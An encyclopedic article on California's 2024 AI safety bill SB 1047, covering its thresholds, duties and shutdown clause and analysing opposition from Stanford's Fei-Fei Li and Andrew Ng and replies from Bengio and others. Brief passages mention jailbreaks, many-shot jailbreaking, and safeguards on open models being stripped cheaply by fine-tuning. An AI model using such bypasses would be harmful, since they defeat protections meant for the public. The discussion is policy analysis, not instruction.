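# Stanford AI Lab faculty and California's SB 1047

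## What SB 1047 required and who at the Stanford AI Lab spoke about it

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, both former directors of the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL), publicly opposed it. Li warned that it would damage open models and academic research, and Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than models. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

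### Which models the bill covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its wording changed several times in 2024, and some of the best-known criticisms concern earlier drafts. The enrolled bill, which is the text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

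The bill's duties applied to "covered models." A newly trained model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also qualified if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers estimated these costs themselves, and their estimates had to be reasonable. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted for inflation.

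These thresholds were high for 2024. In its analysis of the June draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold.

The bill defined a "developer" as whoever did the training that crossed a threshold. A start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model was therefore not a developer and had none of a developer's duties. Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold as a response to concerns from the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). "Open source" in this debate usually meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

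The bill had a separate category for altered copies of a model, the "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to consider the risks from derivatives as well as from the model itself. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could do this reliably. Under the June draft, the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing power used to train the model, but far smaller amounts can change how a model behaves. The committee compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's guidance that behavior starts to shift after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer.

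The enrolled bill narrowed the category of derivatives, intentionally or not. It included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, but it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court might have looked beyond the literal reading, since the bill also called for liberal construction in line with its purposes, and a harm could still count if the original model had "materially enabled" it.

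### Critical harm

The damage the bill aimed to prevent had its own term, "critical harm". It covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
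- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The exclusions matter as much as the list for any argument about developer liability. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere in public. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Deepfakes, bias and ordinary fraud fell outside the definition unless they reached a comparable scale.

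### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. It had to explain how the developer would avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how it would test for that risk, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff had to take responsibility for the protocol and review it every year. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request. It also had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers.

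Throughout these duties, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care", meaning the precautions that a court would expect a sensible person to take in the same position. The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive" under the bill, so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed a win.

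The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called the "kill switch". This meant halting the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". The June draft had applied that qualifier only to derivatives. In the ordinary sense of the words, a developer does not control a copy of an open-weight model running on a stranger's machine.

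Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and make the model's actions traceable to it as far as was reasonable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The state did not license or approve models in advance, so the developer judged the risk itself, though a court might later disagree.

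Several duties continued after release. From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted version of the report. A chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance; the June draft had required a certification under penalty of perjury. Developers had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user asking it to, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

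The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. Developers could not stop employees from warning the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of the safety duties, or punish them for it. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The protections also covered warnings about dangerous models below the thresholds. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

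The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off that capacity. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and two for academics with expertise in AI, would have approved the agency's regulations. The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers, though this part depended on later funding in the state budget.

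### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General could have enforced the bill by bringing a civil action. The main penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, about the minimum for a newly trained model to be covered, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

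These penalties applied only to violations, from January 1, 2026 onward, that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A late audit alone would not have triggered them. The threshold was still well below critical harm, since an injury would have been enough without mass casualties. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders, and the clause on court orders did not require that harm had already occurred. The bill voided contract terms that shifted developers' liability onto customers.

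### From introduction to passage

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. It had a hearing on April 2, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's privacy committee considered it on June 18. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it along party lines, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, and Wiener accepted amendments that softened its enforcement. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate passed the amended text on August 29. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a legislative record, dates the veto to September 29, one day before the governor's deadline.

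### The Stanford speakers

Li directed the lab from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*. HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, is separate from the lab and more active in policy. In 2024 Li was a professor of computer science and co-director of HAI, and CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, used those titles when it welcomed her opposition to the bill. Her main statement was an August 6 opinion article in Fortune, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). The byline lists her as a computer scientist and mentions neither the lab nor HAI. The bill had not yet cleared the Appropriations Committee when the article appeared, and lawmakers later amended the text she criticized.

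Ng is also a former director of the lab, according to the World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng*. During the dispute he was a part-time adjunct professor at Stanford but worked mostly in business, as managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. He argued against the bill in press interviews, on social media and in a letter to readers, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Neither he nor Li claimed to speak for the lab.

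Surya Ganguli, an associate professor of applied physics, was a less prominent critic. He was one of 228 people who signed an *Open Letter* in September 2024 asking Newsom to veto the bill, and he added a comment: "Regulate use cases. Don't make people scared to develop and release open source models."

Whether all three count as lab faculty depends on how strictly the term is defined. In August 2026, the Stanford AI Lab's *Faculty* page had Li in the main list and Ng and Ganguli under "Affiliated Faculty". The page is only a rough guide to 2024 because membership had changed since the dispute. Yejin Choi, for example, was in the main list but had been at the University of Washington in September 2024.

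No public position on SB 1047 was found for the lab itself, for Christopher Manning, whom Stanford HAI listed as the lab's director in February 2025, or for Percy Liang, another professor in the main list. Liang did put his name to a broader statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), together with Li and two other members of the lab's faculty, Dan Jurafsky and Sanmi Koyejo. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* appeared in September 2024, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, and warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks it addressed. Despite its timing, the warning is general and is weak evidence that Liang, Jurafsky or Koyejo opposed SB 1047.

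Other lists of critics name no additional professors from the lab. CalChamber described a letter against the bill from academic researchers, but the Stanford signers were postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation by the bill's opponents, quotes Li and Ng but no other Stanford professor.

Outside the lab, opinion at Stanford was divided. Sneha Revanur, an undergraduate, founded Encode Justice, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations. Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, criticized the bill after the veto in The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), arguing that rules should address the technology's impact rather than the technology itself. He did favor considering mandatory incident reporting, a version of which was in SB 1047. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe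 Coming?*, Mark Lemley of the law school called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and was unsure that the benefits justified the costs. He gave an AI designed to write poetry as an example of overreach, but the bill would have covered such a model only if it crossed the same computing and cost thresholds as any other.

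## Fei-Fei Li's case on open models and academic research

Li criticized SB 1047 in an August 6 article in Fortune. She argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, and would require a "kill switch" that would "devastate the open-source community." She also argued that it would cripple research in universities and the public sector, that its threshold for deciding which models to regulate was arbitrary, and that it ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. Li added that she was not against governing AI, and she offered to work with Wiener on different legislation.

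Li was writing about the July 3 version of the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), which lists the date of every amendment, shows no further change until August 19. Some of her claims fit the July text better than the bill Newsom received.

### Liability, the threshold and the missing harms

The complaint about liability overlaps with Ng's argument for regulating uses of AI instead of models. Li emphasized "budding coders and entrepreneurs", who she argued could not predict every use of their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this concern among the misunderstandings of the bill, because only developers above the thresholds had any duties. The July text also required "reasonable assurance" rather than perfect foresight, and defined it as something less than full or practical certainty.

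Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but for a newly trained model the bill required both. Wiener had added the cost test because computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would have caught smaller and smaller companies over time. Li was right that the threshold measured danger only indirectly. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted SB 1047, which regulated models by their complexity, with Colorado's AI law, which regulates them by sector or application. But Li did not propose a better measure, and the bill required regulators to revise the operation count in light of how much computing power dangerous models had used.

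Li was also right that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes. But she was wrong to call these "the very real issues it was authored to solve", because Wiener wrote the bill to prevent catastrophes. Her real disagreement was with his priorities. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, made the same complaint in a letter to him the next day, according to CalChamber.

### The "kill switch" on August 6

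Li wrote that the bill required every model over the threshold to include a mechanism for shutting it down at any time. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that someone might delete it.

In the July 3 text, which CalMatters reproduces, a "full shutdown" meant stopping any of the following: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer." That last condition applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

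Critics could read the list literally. The drafters limited one item to what the developer controlled but did not limit the item above it, and courts often treat such differences as deliberate. On that reading, a developer had to be able to stop a covered model wherever it was running. Nobody can do that once other people have downloaded the weights, so a company that planned an open release could not have complied.

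The bill could also be read more narrowly. It counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy fell under the third item, where the limit applied. "A covered model" then meant only the original in the developer's hands. This reading makes better sense of the whole definition and matches what Wiener said he intended. But a company about to spend $100 million on training would not want to depend on a court adopting it.

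The gap appeared while legislators were trying to reassure open-source developers. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that at a town hall, before the bill had a $100 million threshold, Wiener said the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify it. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that an amendment in early June then exempted models whose license "was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". Many open licenses fit this description because anyone who accepts the terms can use the model.

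The June 20 amendment replaced that exemption with a limit based on the developer's control, but the limit applied only to derivatives. In its analysis of the change, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community to "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch." But the committee's summary of the definition listed "a covered model" without that limit.

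Legislators narrowed the bill's shutdown requirement in August. By August 22, sixteen days after Li's article, the text read "a covered model controlled by a developer", and the enrolled bill kept those words. The enrolled bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

This history is why Brookings, which accused the bill's opponents of several misrepresentations, called Li's case "more ambiguous." It credited her with arguing that developers cannot control models after release. Her actual argument, that programmers would fear deletion, was weaker. The July text gave that fear some basis, because it let courts order a developer to delete a covered model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. But an order against the developer would not have erased a copy on a university's computer. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors,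 wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion orders. Courts could still have issued injunctions.

Li therefore overstated a real problem in the July text, and her claim was no longer accurate by the time the bill reached Newsom.

The bill kept a different shutdown requirement, under which operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model. The duty applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would need about 11.6 days, even at full theoretical speed, to perform the 10^26 operations in the main threshold. The duty covered any resources the customer was using to train or operate models, including small models and models that someone else had developed. An operator could therefore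 have stopped an open-weight model running on rented machines, though few university groups could afford to rent enough capacity to train a covered model.

### Three cases

Li conceded that academic models were below the bill's threshold in 2024, but she worried that universities would cross it if governments invested more in public research. The bill's effect on universities and small companies would have depended on what they were doing.

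A student who downloaded a covered model and spent $50,000 fine-tuning it would have had no duties under the enrolled bill, which set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The July text had no such minimum and counted only operations, but she would have been safe under that too. The main threshold paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, or $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that price, $50,000 buys 5×10^22 operations, one six-hundredth of the amount that would have made her a developer. Li's computer science students could have kept studying open-weight models without filing anything.

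Under the July text, a start-up that spent $12 million on fine-tuning a model with exactly 3×10^25 operations would have had all the duties of a developer, regardless of the cost. That rule would have covered more small companies as computing power became cheaper, so Li's concern for "little tech" had some force when she wrote. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum, but this start-up's spending exceeds it.

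The enrolled bill was also inconsistent at exactly 3×10^25 operations. It defined a covered model as one fine-tuned with at least that amount, but a developer as someone who used more than that amount. Under a literal reading, the start-up had made a covered model without becoming a developer. Its model was also still a derivative of the original, since that category included models fine-tuned with up to and including 3×10^25 operations. One more operation would have resolved the inconsistency by making the start-up a developer, and a sensible company would have assumed that it already had a developer's duties.

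The third case is a private university that trains a new model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of $120 million. It would have been a developer under both texts, because the bill applied to any "person", including corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", and had no exemption for universities. The university would have had all of a developer's duties, with a maximum penalty of $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for each later one.

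Research use could also have triggered the risk assessment that the enrolled bill required for any use beyond training and evaluation. If the university's chemists used the model to help plan experiments, that would probably have counted, even if nobody outside the campus had access.

Public universities would probably have had no direct duties under the bill. In its definition of "person," the word "other" in "any other nongovernmental organization" suggests that everything earlier in the list was also nongovernmental. The University of California, as part of the state, would then not have been a "person" and could not have been a developer. This reading is uncertain because the list included corporations, and the university's governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation. If it is right, Stanford would have had duties for a $120 million model that Berkeley would not have had for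 the same model. That is hard to reconcile with Li's claim that the bill would cripple public-sector research, at least as far as direct duties are concerned.

California legislators could have exempted private universities from SB 1047 with one sentence. A 2025 bill in the New York State Senate excluded accredited colleges and universities from the category of "large developers" to the extent that they were engaged in academic research.

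Li did not mention another problem for academics in the July text, which required companies selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule. The bill let cluster operators give academic institutions free or discounted access but made no such exception for model developers, so developers' discounts for researchers might have been in doubt. The August amendments removed the pricing rules.

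### CalCompute

Li wanted a "moonshot mentality" toward AI research and more public investment in it. She did not mention that SB 1047 already included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Under the July text, the state's Department of Technology would hire consultants to create the cluster, mainly for research into the safe deployment of large models. Calvin explained that the August amendments moved the project toward the University of California to support academic and open-source researchers who lacked computing power.

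The enrolled bill called for a 14-member consortium, with members from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations and public interest groups. The consortium would have had until January 1, 2026 to report on what CalCompute would cost, who might pay for it, and how to choose which users and projects to support. The cluster would have had its own cloud platform and staff, and if the University of California hosted it, the university could have accepted private donations.

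CalCompute, the planned computing cluster, depended on later funding, so the bill itself gave researchers no computing time. Li had complained that academics were at a disadvantage against large companies, and the bill offered only a plan to address this, while its duties on developers did not depend on funding. If the cluster had ever become large enough for a private university to train a $100 million model on it, that university would have become a developer under the bill.

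### Researchers who depend on released models

Most academics do not train models of this size but study ones that companies have trained and released, so a law can affect their work even if it imposes no duties on them. Li touched on this when she asked how universities would train the next generation if they lacked "access to the proper models and data."

Academic researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford developed the point in a joint statement. Only the University of California signers included faculty. According to CalChamber, the researchers warned that the bill would discourage open model releases "to the detriment of research" and called forecasting AI risks unscientific. They also objected to "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models." This last objection suggests that they were thinking more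 about future models than the ones they already had.

Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip company NVIDIA who signed the September *Open Letter* to Newsom, wrote that the open-source community relied on models from large organizations and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organizations to release weights. Joseph Gonzalez, an associate professor at Berkeley who also signed, added that research on AI safety itself needed open models. Signers of a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They also warned of harm to interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

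The bill's text supports this argument because the duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, correct a weakness or withdraw the model, but it can't do these things once it has published the weights. Brookings noted that determined users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. Companies also earn little directly from giving weights away, so even a modest legal risk might have deterred them.

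The bill would have had a limited effect on open models at first. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the main threshold, which would put every open-weight model available in mid-2024 outside the bill. Future models would have posed a problem only if they created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings pointed out that negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the bill mattered for open releases only where it went further than existing law.

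Meta, then the most prominent American company releasing large open-weight models, objected to the bill. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta's decisions mattered greatly to academics, but the letter is weak evidence of what Meta would have done if the bill had passed, because a company opposing a bill has reason to exaggerate its effects.

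### Bengio's reply

In a reply to Li that Fortune published on August 15, Yoshua Bengio (2024) called SB 1047 a "bare minimum" and argued that it would legally bind leading AI companies to promises they had already made voluntarily. He wrote that the bill let developers assess their own risks and that its focus on models costing over $100 million would protect smaller companies.

Bengio said that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models under their control, and that this exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. Wiener intended this exception, but the bill did not yet include it. The July 3 text, still current on August 15, referred to "a covered model" without qualification. Li had described the wording too harshly, but Bengio's description was too generous.

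He was franker about open models in general, writing that for those much more advanced than the models of 2024, compliance "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise." He meant this as a point in the bill's favor. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use, and noted that nobody could take the model back. However, SB 1047 would not have covered that harm, which was closer to the deepfakes Li wanted lawmakers to address.

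Bengio and the academic critics both expected the bill to make it harder to release the most capable open models. The critics thought this would hurt research. Bengio thought that some models might be too dangerous to release, and that a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, should decide how much risk to accept. He did not discuss what universities would lose if companies released fewer models, and Li did not discuss what should happen if an open model turned out to be capable of causing mass casualties.

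### The authors' connections

Critics of Li's article pointed to a possible conflict of interest. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of the bill's most vocal opponents, had invested in World Labs, the AI start-up that Li co-founded in 2024. Fortune did not tell readers about the investment, and Li does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. The investment gave readers a reason to check her claims, but the July text was flawed regardless.

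Fortune did disclose a connection on the other side, noting at the end of Bengio's article that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece.

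## Andrew Ng's case for regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated a technology, and he thought lawmakers should regulate its uses instead. He made the argument three times in the summer of 2024, twice in The Batch, the weekly newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI, and once in TIME. His first letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, appeared on June 5. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* followed five weekly issues later, which would be July 10, and dealt mostly with the bill's drafting. The TIME article, *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), came out on August 29, the day the Senate passed the final text.

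### The motor, the blender and the bomb

Ng defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific implementation for a particular customer's needs. An electric motor is a technology. It becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

Ng's first premise, which he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was that safety is a property of applications rather than of AI models. He compared a model to the motor in a blender, since nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

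He then argued that the maker of a general tool cannot prevent every misuse of it, and he gave technical evidence for this in AI. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Ng wrote that there was no known defense. Closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around those refusals. He cited many-shot jailbreaking, a hard-to-defend-against attack that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had published.

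Ng's last premise was that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no blenders or dialysis machines. Ng concluded that SB 1047 would have the same effect on AI developers, especially those who release open models.

Ng favored outlawing nonconsensual deepfake pornography, setting standards for watermarking AI-generated content, and spending more on safety research. In TIME, he praised the US Senate for passing the Defiance Act, which dealt with such deepfakes, and the Federal Trade Commission for acting against fake product reviews.

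### How far the analogy holds

A motor adds little to a bomb's danger, because the explosive does the damage and a bomb-maker who can't get one motor can buy another. Many harmful uses of AI are similar. Whether a polite email is part of a fraud depends on who receives it and why it was sent, and the model that drafts it may not have that information. Ng's first premise works well for harms like this, which SB 1047 mostly didn't cover.

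The bill targeted models that supply what an attacker lacks. If a model gave an untrained person a working method for making a pathogen, it would be more like the explosive than the motor. The definition of critical harm reflected this difference by requiring that a model cause or "materially enable" the damage. Calvin said a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

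The bill was harsher in one respect than the comparison with motors suggests. It excluded harm from publicly accessible information only if the information was available from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative." A developer therefore could not have used this exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answer.

Rules on use may also add little when the use is already a serious crime, because someone prepared to kill thousands of people is unlikely to be deterred by another law about AI. A large developer is much easier to regulate because it has offices, lawyers and a business to lose. Ng's articles did not address this problem. His examples of good regulation concerned deepfakes and fake reviews, where rules on use are more useful.

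The bill also covered harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight. The distinction between models and uses is less useful in these cases too, because there may be no misuser to punish. Ng could have replied that such a system is an application and that whoever deployed it should be held responsible, but the deployer might also be the company that trained the model.

Ng's wording became more cautious over the summer. In June he called safety "a property of applications, not a property of technologies." In August he wrote that it "depends much more on its downstream application than on the technology itself." The later version is easier to defend, but it leaves room for regulating an unusually dangerous model.

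Surya Ganguli sided with Ng by adding "Regulate use cases" to his signature on the veto letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. He also called open source the "life blood of innovation" in the internet, operating systems and computer security. The letter warned about the bill's effects on open-source development, investment and small businesses, but did not distinguish technologies from applications. Another signer, John Twigg, wanted Newsom to regulate applications such as "bio terror, fraud", both of which were already illegal. The letter's page lists its last update as September 16, 2023, but the year should be 2024 because Wiener had not yet introduced the bill in 2023.

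### Liability for other people's misuse

In June, Ng warned that the bill's "hazardous capability" designation might make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that preventing this was "practically impossible for any AI builder." Legislators amended the bill on the day his letter appeared, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and the enrolled bill's definitions use "critical harm" instead of "hazardous capability."

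Ng's imaginary law on motors would have imposed strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm however careful it has been. SB 1047 did not do this, as Bengio, Hinton, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out on August 7 in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "remarkably light-touch." Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, wrote that the bill imposed the ordinary duty to take reasonable care and created no liability simply because someone misused a model downstream.

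The enrolled bill mostly supports the professors. The Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had broken one of its own duties, and the main safety duties required reasonable care. The bill did not require developers to prevent all misuse, which Ng was right to call impossible.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm was stricter, because it did not mention care. A developer that had tested a model carefully and missed a danger could have argued that the risk was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, but the text did not guarantee that a court would agree.

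Developers already faced liability for harm caused by their models, which counts against Ng's prediction that liability would drive them away. Wiener made this point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a July 1 letter to two of the bill's opponents, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He noted that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law. SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue. Motor manufacturers also continue to make motors even though they can be liable for negligent design.

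But Wiener overstated his case when he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law." The bill left other laws in force, so developers of covered models would have faced its liability in addition to liability under existing law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to him on August 2 that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry.

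Ng's prediction is most plausible for open models, because reasonable care might rule out releasing the weights of a dangerous one. Ng treated the lack of a defense against fine-tuning as a reason not to hold developers responsible, but it is also a reason to test a model before publishing it.

### The charge of science fiction

Bengio and colleagues also replied to "some AI investors" who had said the bill was based on "science fiction scenarios." Ng did not use that phrase in his three articles, though he wrote in TIME of "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms." After the veto, he complained in *A victory for innovation and open source* of "science fiction narratives."

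The professors admitted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered the risks "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing and thought some might emerge within years. Lessig added that OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed the bill, believed or said they believed that their most powerful models might soon pose such risks.

The professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. This is a good answer to the fear of paying for a catastrophe, since a harmless model would never cause one. It responds less well to Ng's complaint about compliance costs, because the developer of a harmless covered model would still have had to pay for audits and legal advice, though the professors thought this burden was modest.

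They compared AI with airplanes and drugs, which government and industry had made much safer. Ng could have replied that both are applications. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from the aircraft, but as aircraft engines, not as motors for any purpose.

### Perjury, the Frontier Model Division and vague standards

In his July letter, Ng criticized the bill's wording. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, including an analysis of the harms their models might cause. He asked how a team could do this when even leading researchers were unsure what those harms were, and warned of fines and jail time.

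Wiener had answered a similar claim from Y Combinator nine days earlier. He wrote that perjury requires a knowingly false statement under oath, which excludes incorrect predictions about a model: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Ng partly conceded this when he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show that they "had no intent to lie." Brookings agreed with Wiener about the legal standard and noted that perjury charges are rare, but it also reported warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

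The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability, while existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied. Developers faced less legal risk, but they still had to assess the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" their models might reasonably cause. This was almost the same wording Ng had quoted, so his question was no easier to answer.

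Ng also criticized the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that would have received the certifications. He thought its unelected five-member board would be easy for lobbyists to influence, and he feared that the Division could arbitrarily change the fine-tuning threshold until small teams had to hire auditors.

The amendments abolished the Division but moved its main powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a board of nine instead of five. They protected small teams better with the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. Calvin explained that developers would also count only their own fine-tuning, not earlier work by others on the model. However, unelected officials kept much of their power and gained some over auditors, because the agency could issue binding rules where the Division could only have issued guidance.

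Ng also objected to vague standards such as "reasonable" and "appropriate." He imagined a developer who took sensible precautions, and an "aggressive prosecutor" who persuaded a jury years later that those precautions had been inadequate. He wrote of a possible "conviction", but a dispute about reasonableness would have been a civil case. Under negligence law, jurors are also supposed to judge people by what they could have known at the time, though this may be difficult for jurors who know how things turned out.

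One of Ng's examples was a duty to protect models and their derivatives against misuse and unsafe modification. In the enrolled bill, this was a cybersecurity duty, and the only derivatives it covered were those "controlled by the developer." It would not have required developers to police copies that other people had downloaded.

The amendments only partly answered Ng's criticism. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard with hundreds of years of precedent. Brookings expected this to bring more legal certainty and probably less rigor in safety. But those precedents were not about training frontier models, so the first developers sued would have had little guidance beyond the bill's four factors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the veto letter, predicted that companies would copy one another to avoid liability and that safety practices would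 stop improving.

### Lawsuits before any harm

The August amendments also narrowed the grounds for suing before harm occurred. Wiener had written in a July 1 letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs," but Brookings described the earlier text as allowing suits over negligent safety practices before any harm. Wiener's position in August is also hard to reconcile with his letter. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Anthropic wanted to end "broad pre-harm enforcement" and that Wiener was reluctant to give it up entirely.

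The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Brookings thought this greatly weakened the bill's protections, but it overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could no longer sue until critical harm was imminent, because the enrolled bill still allowed injunctions. Calvin noted that existing law made injunctions hard to obtain, since the wrongful act had to threaten irreparable injury.

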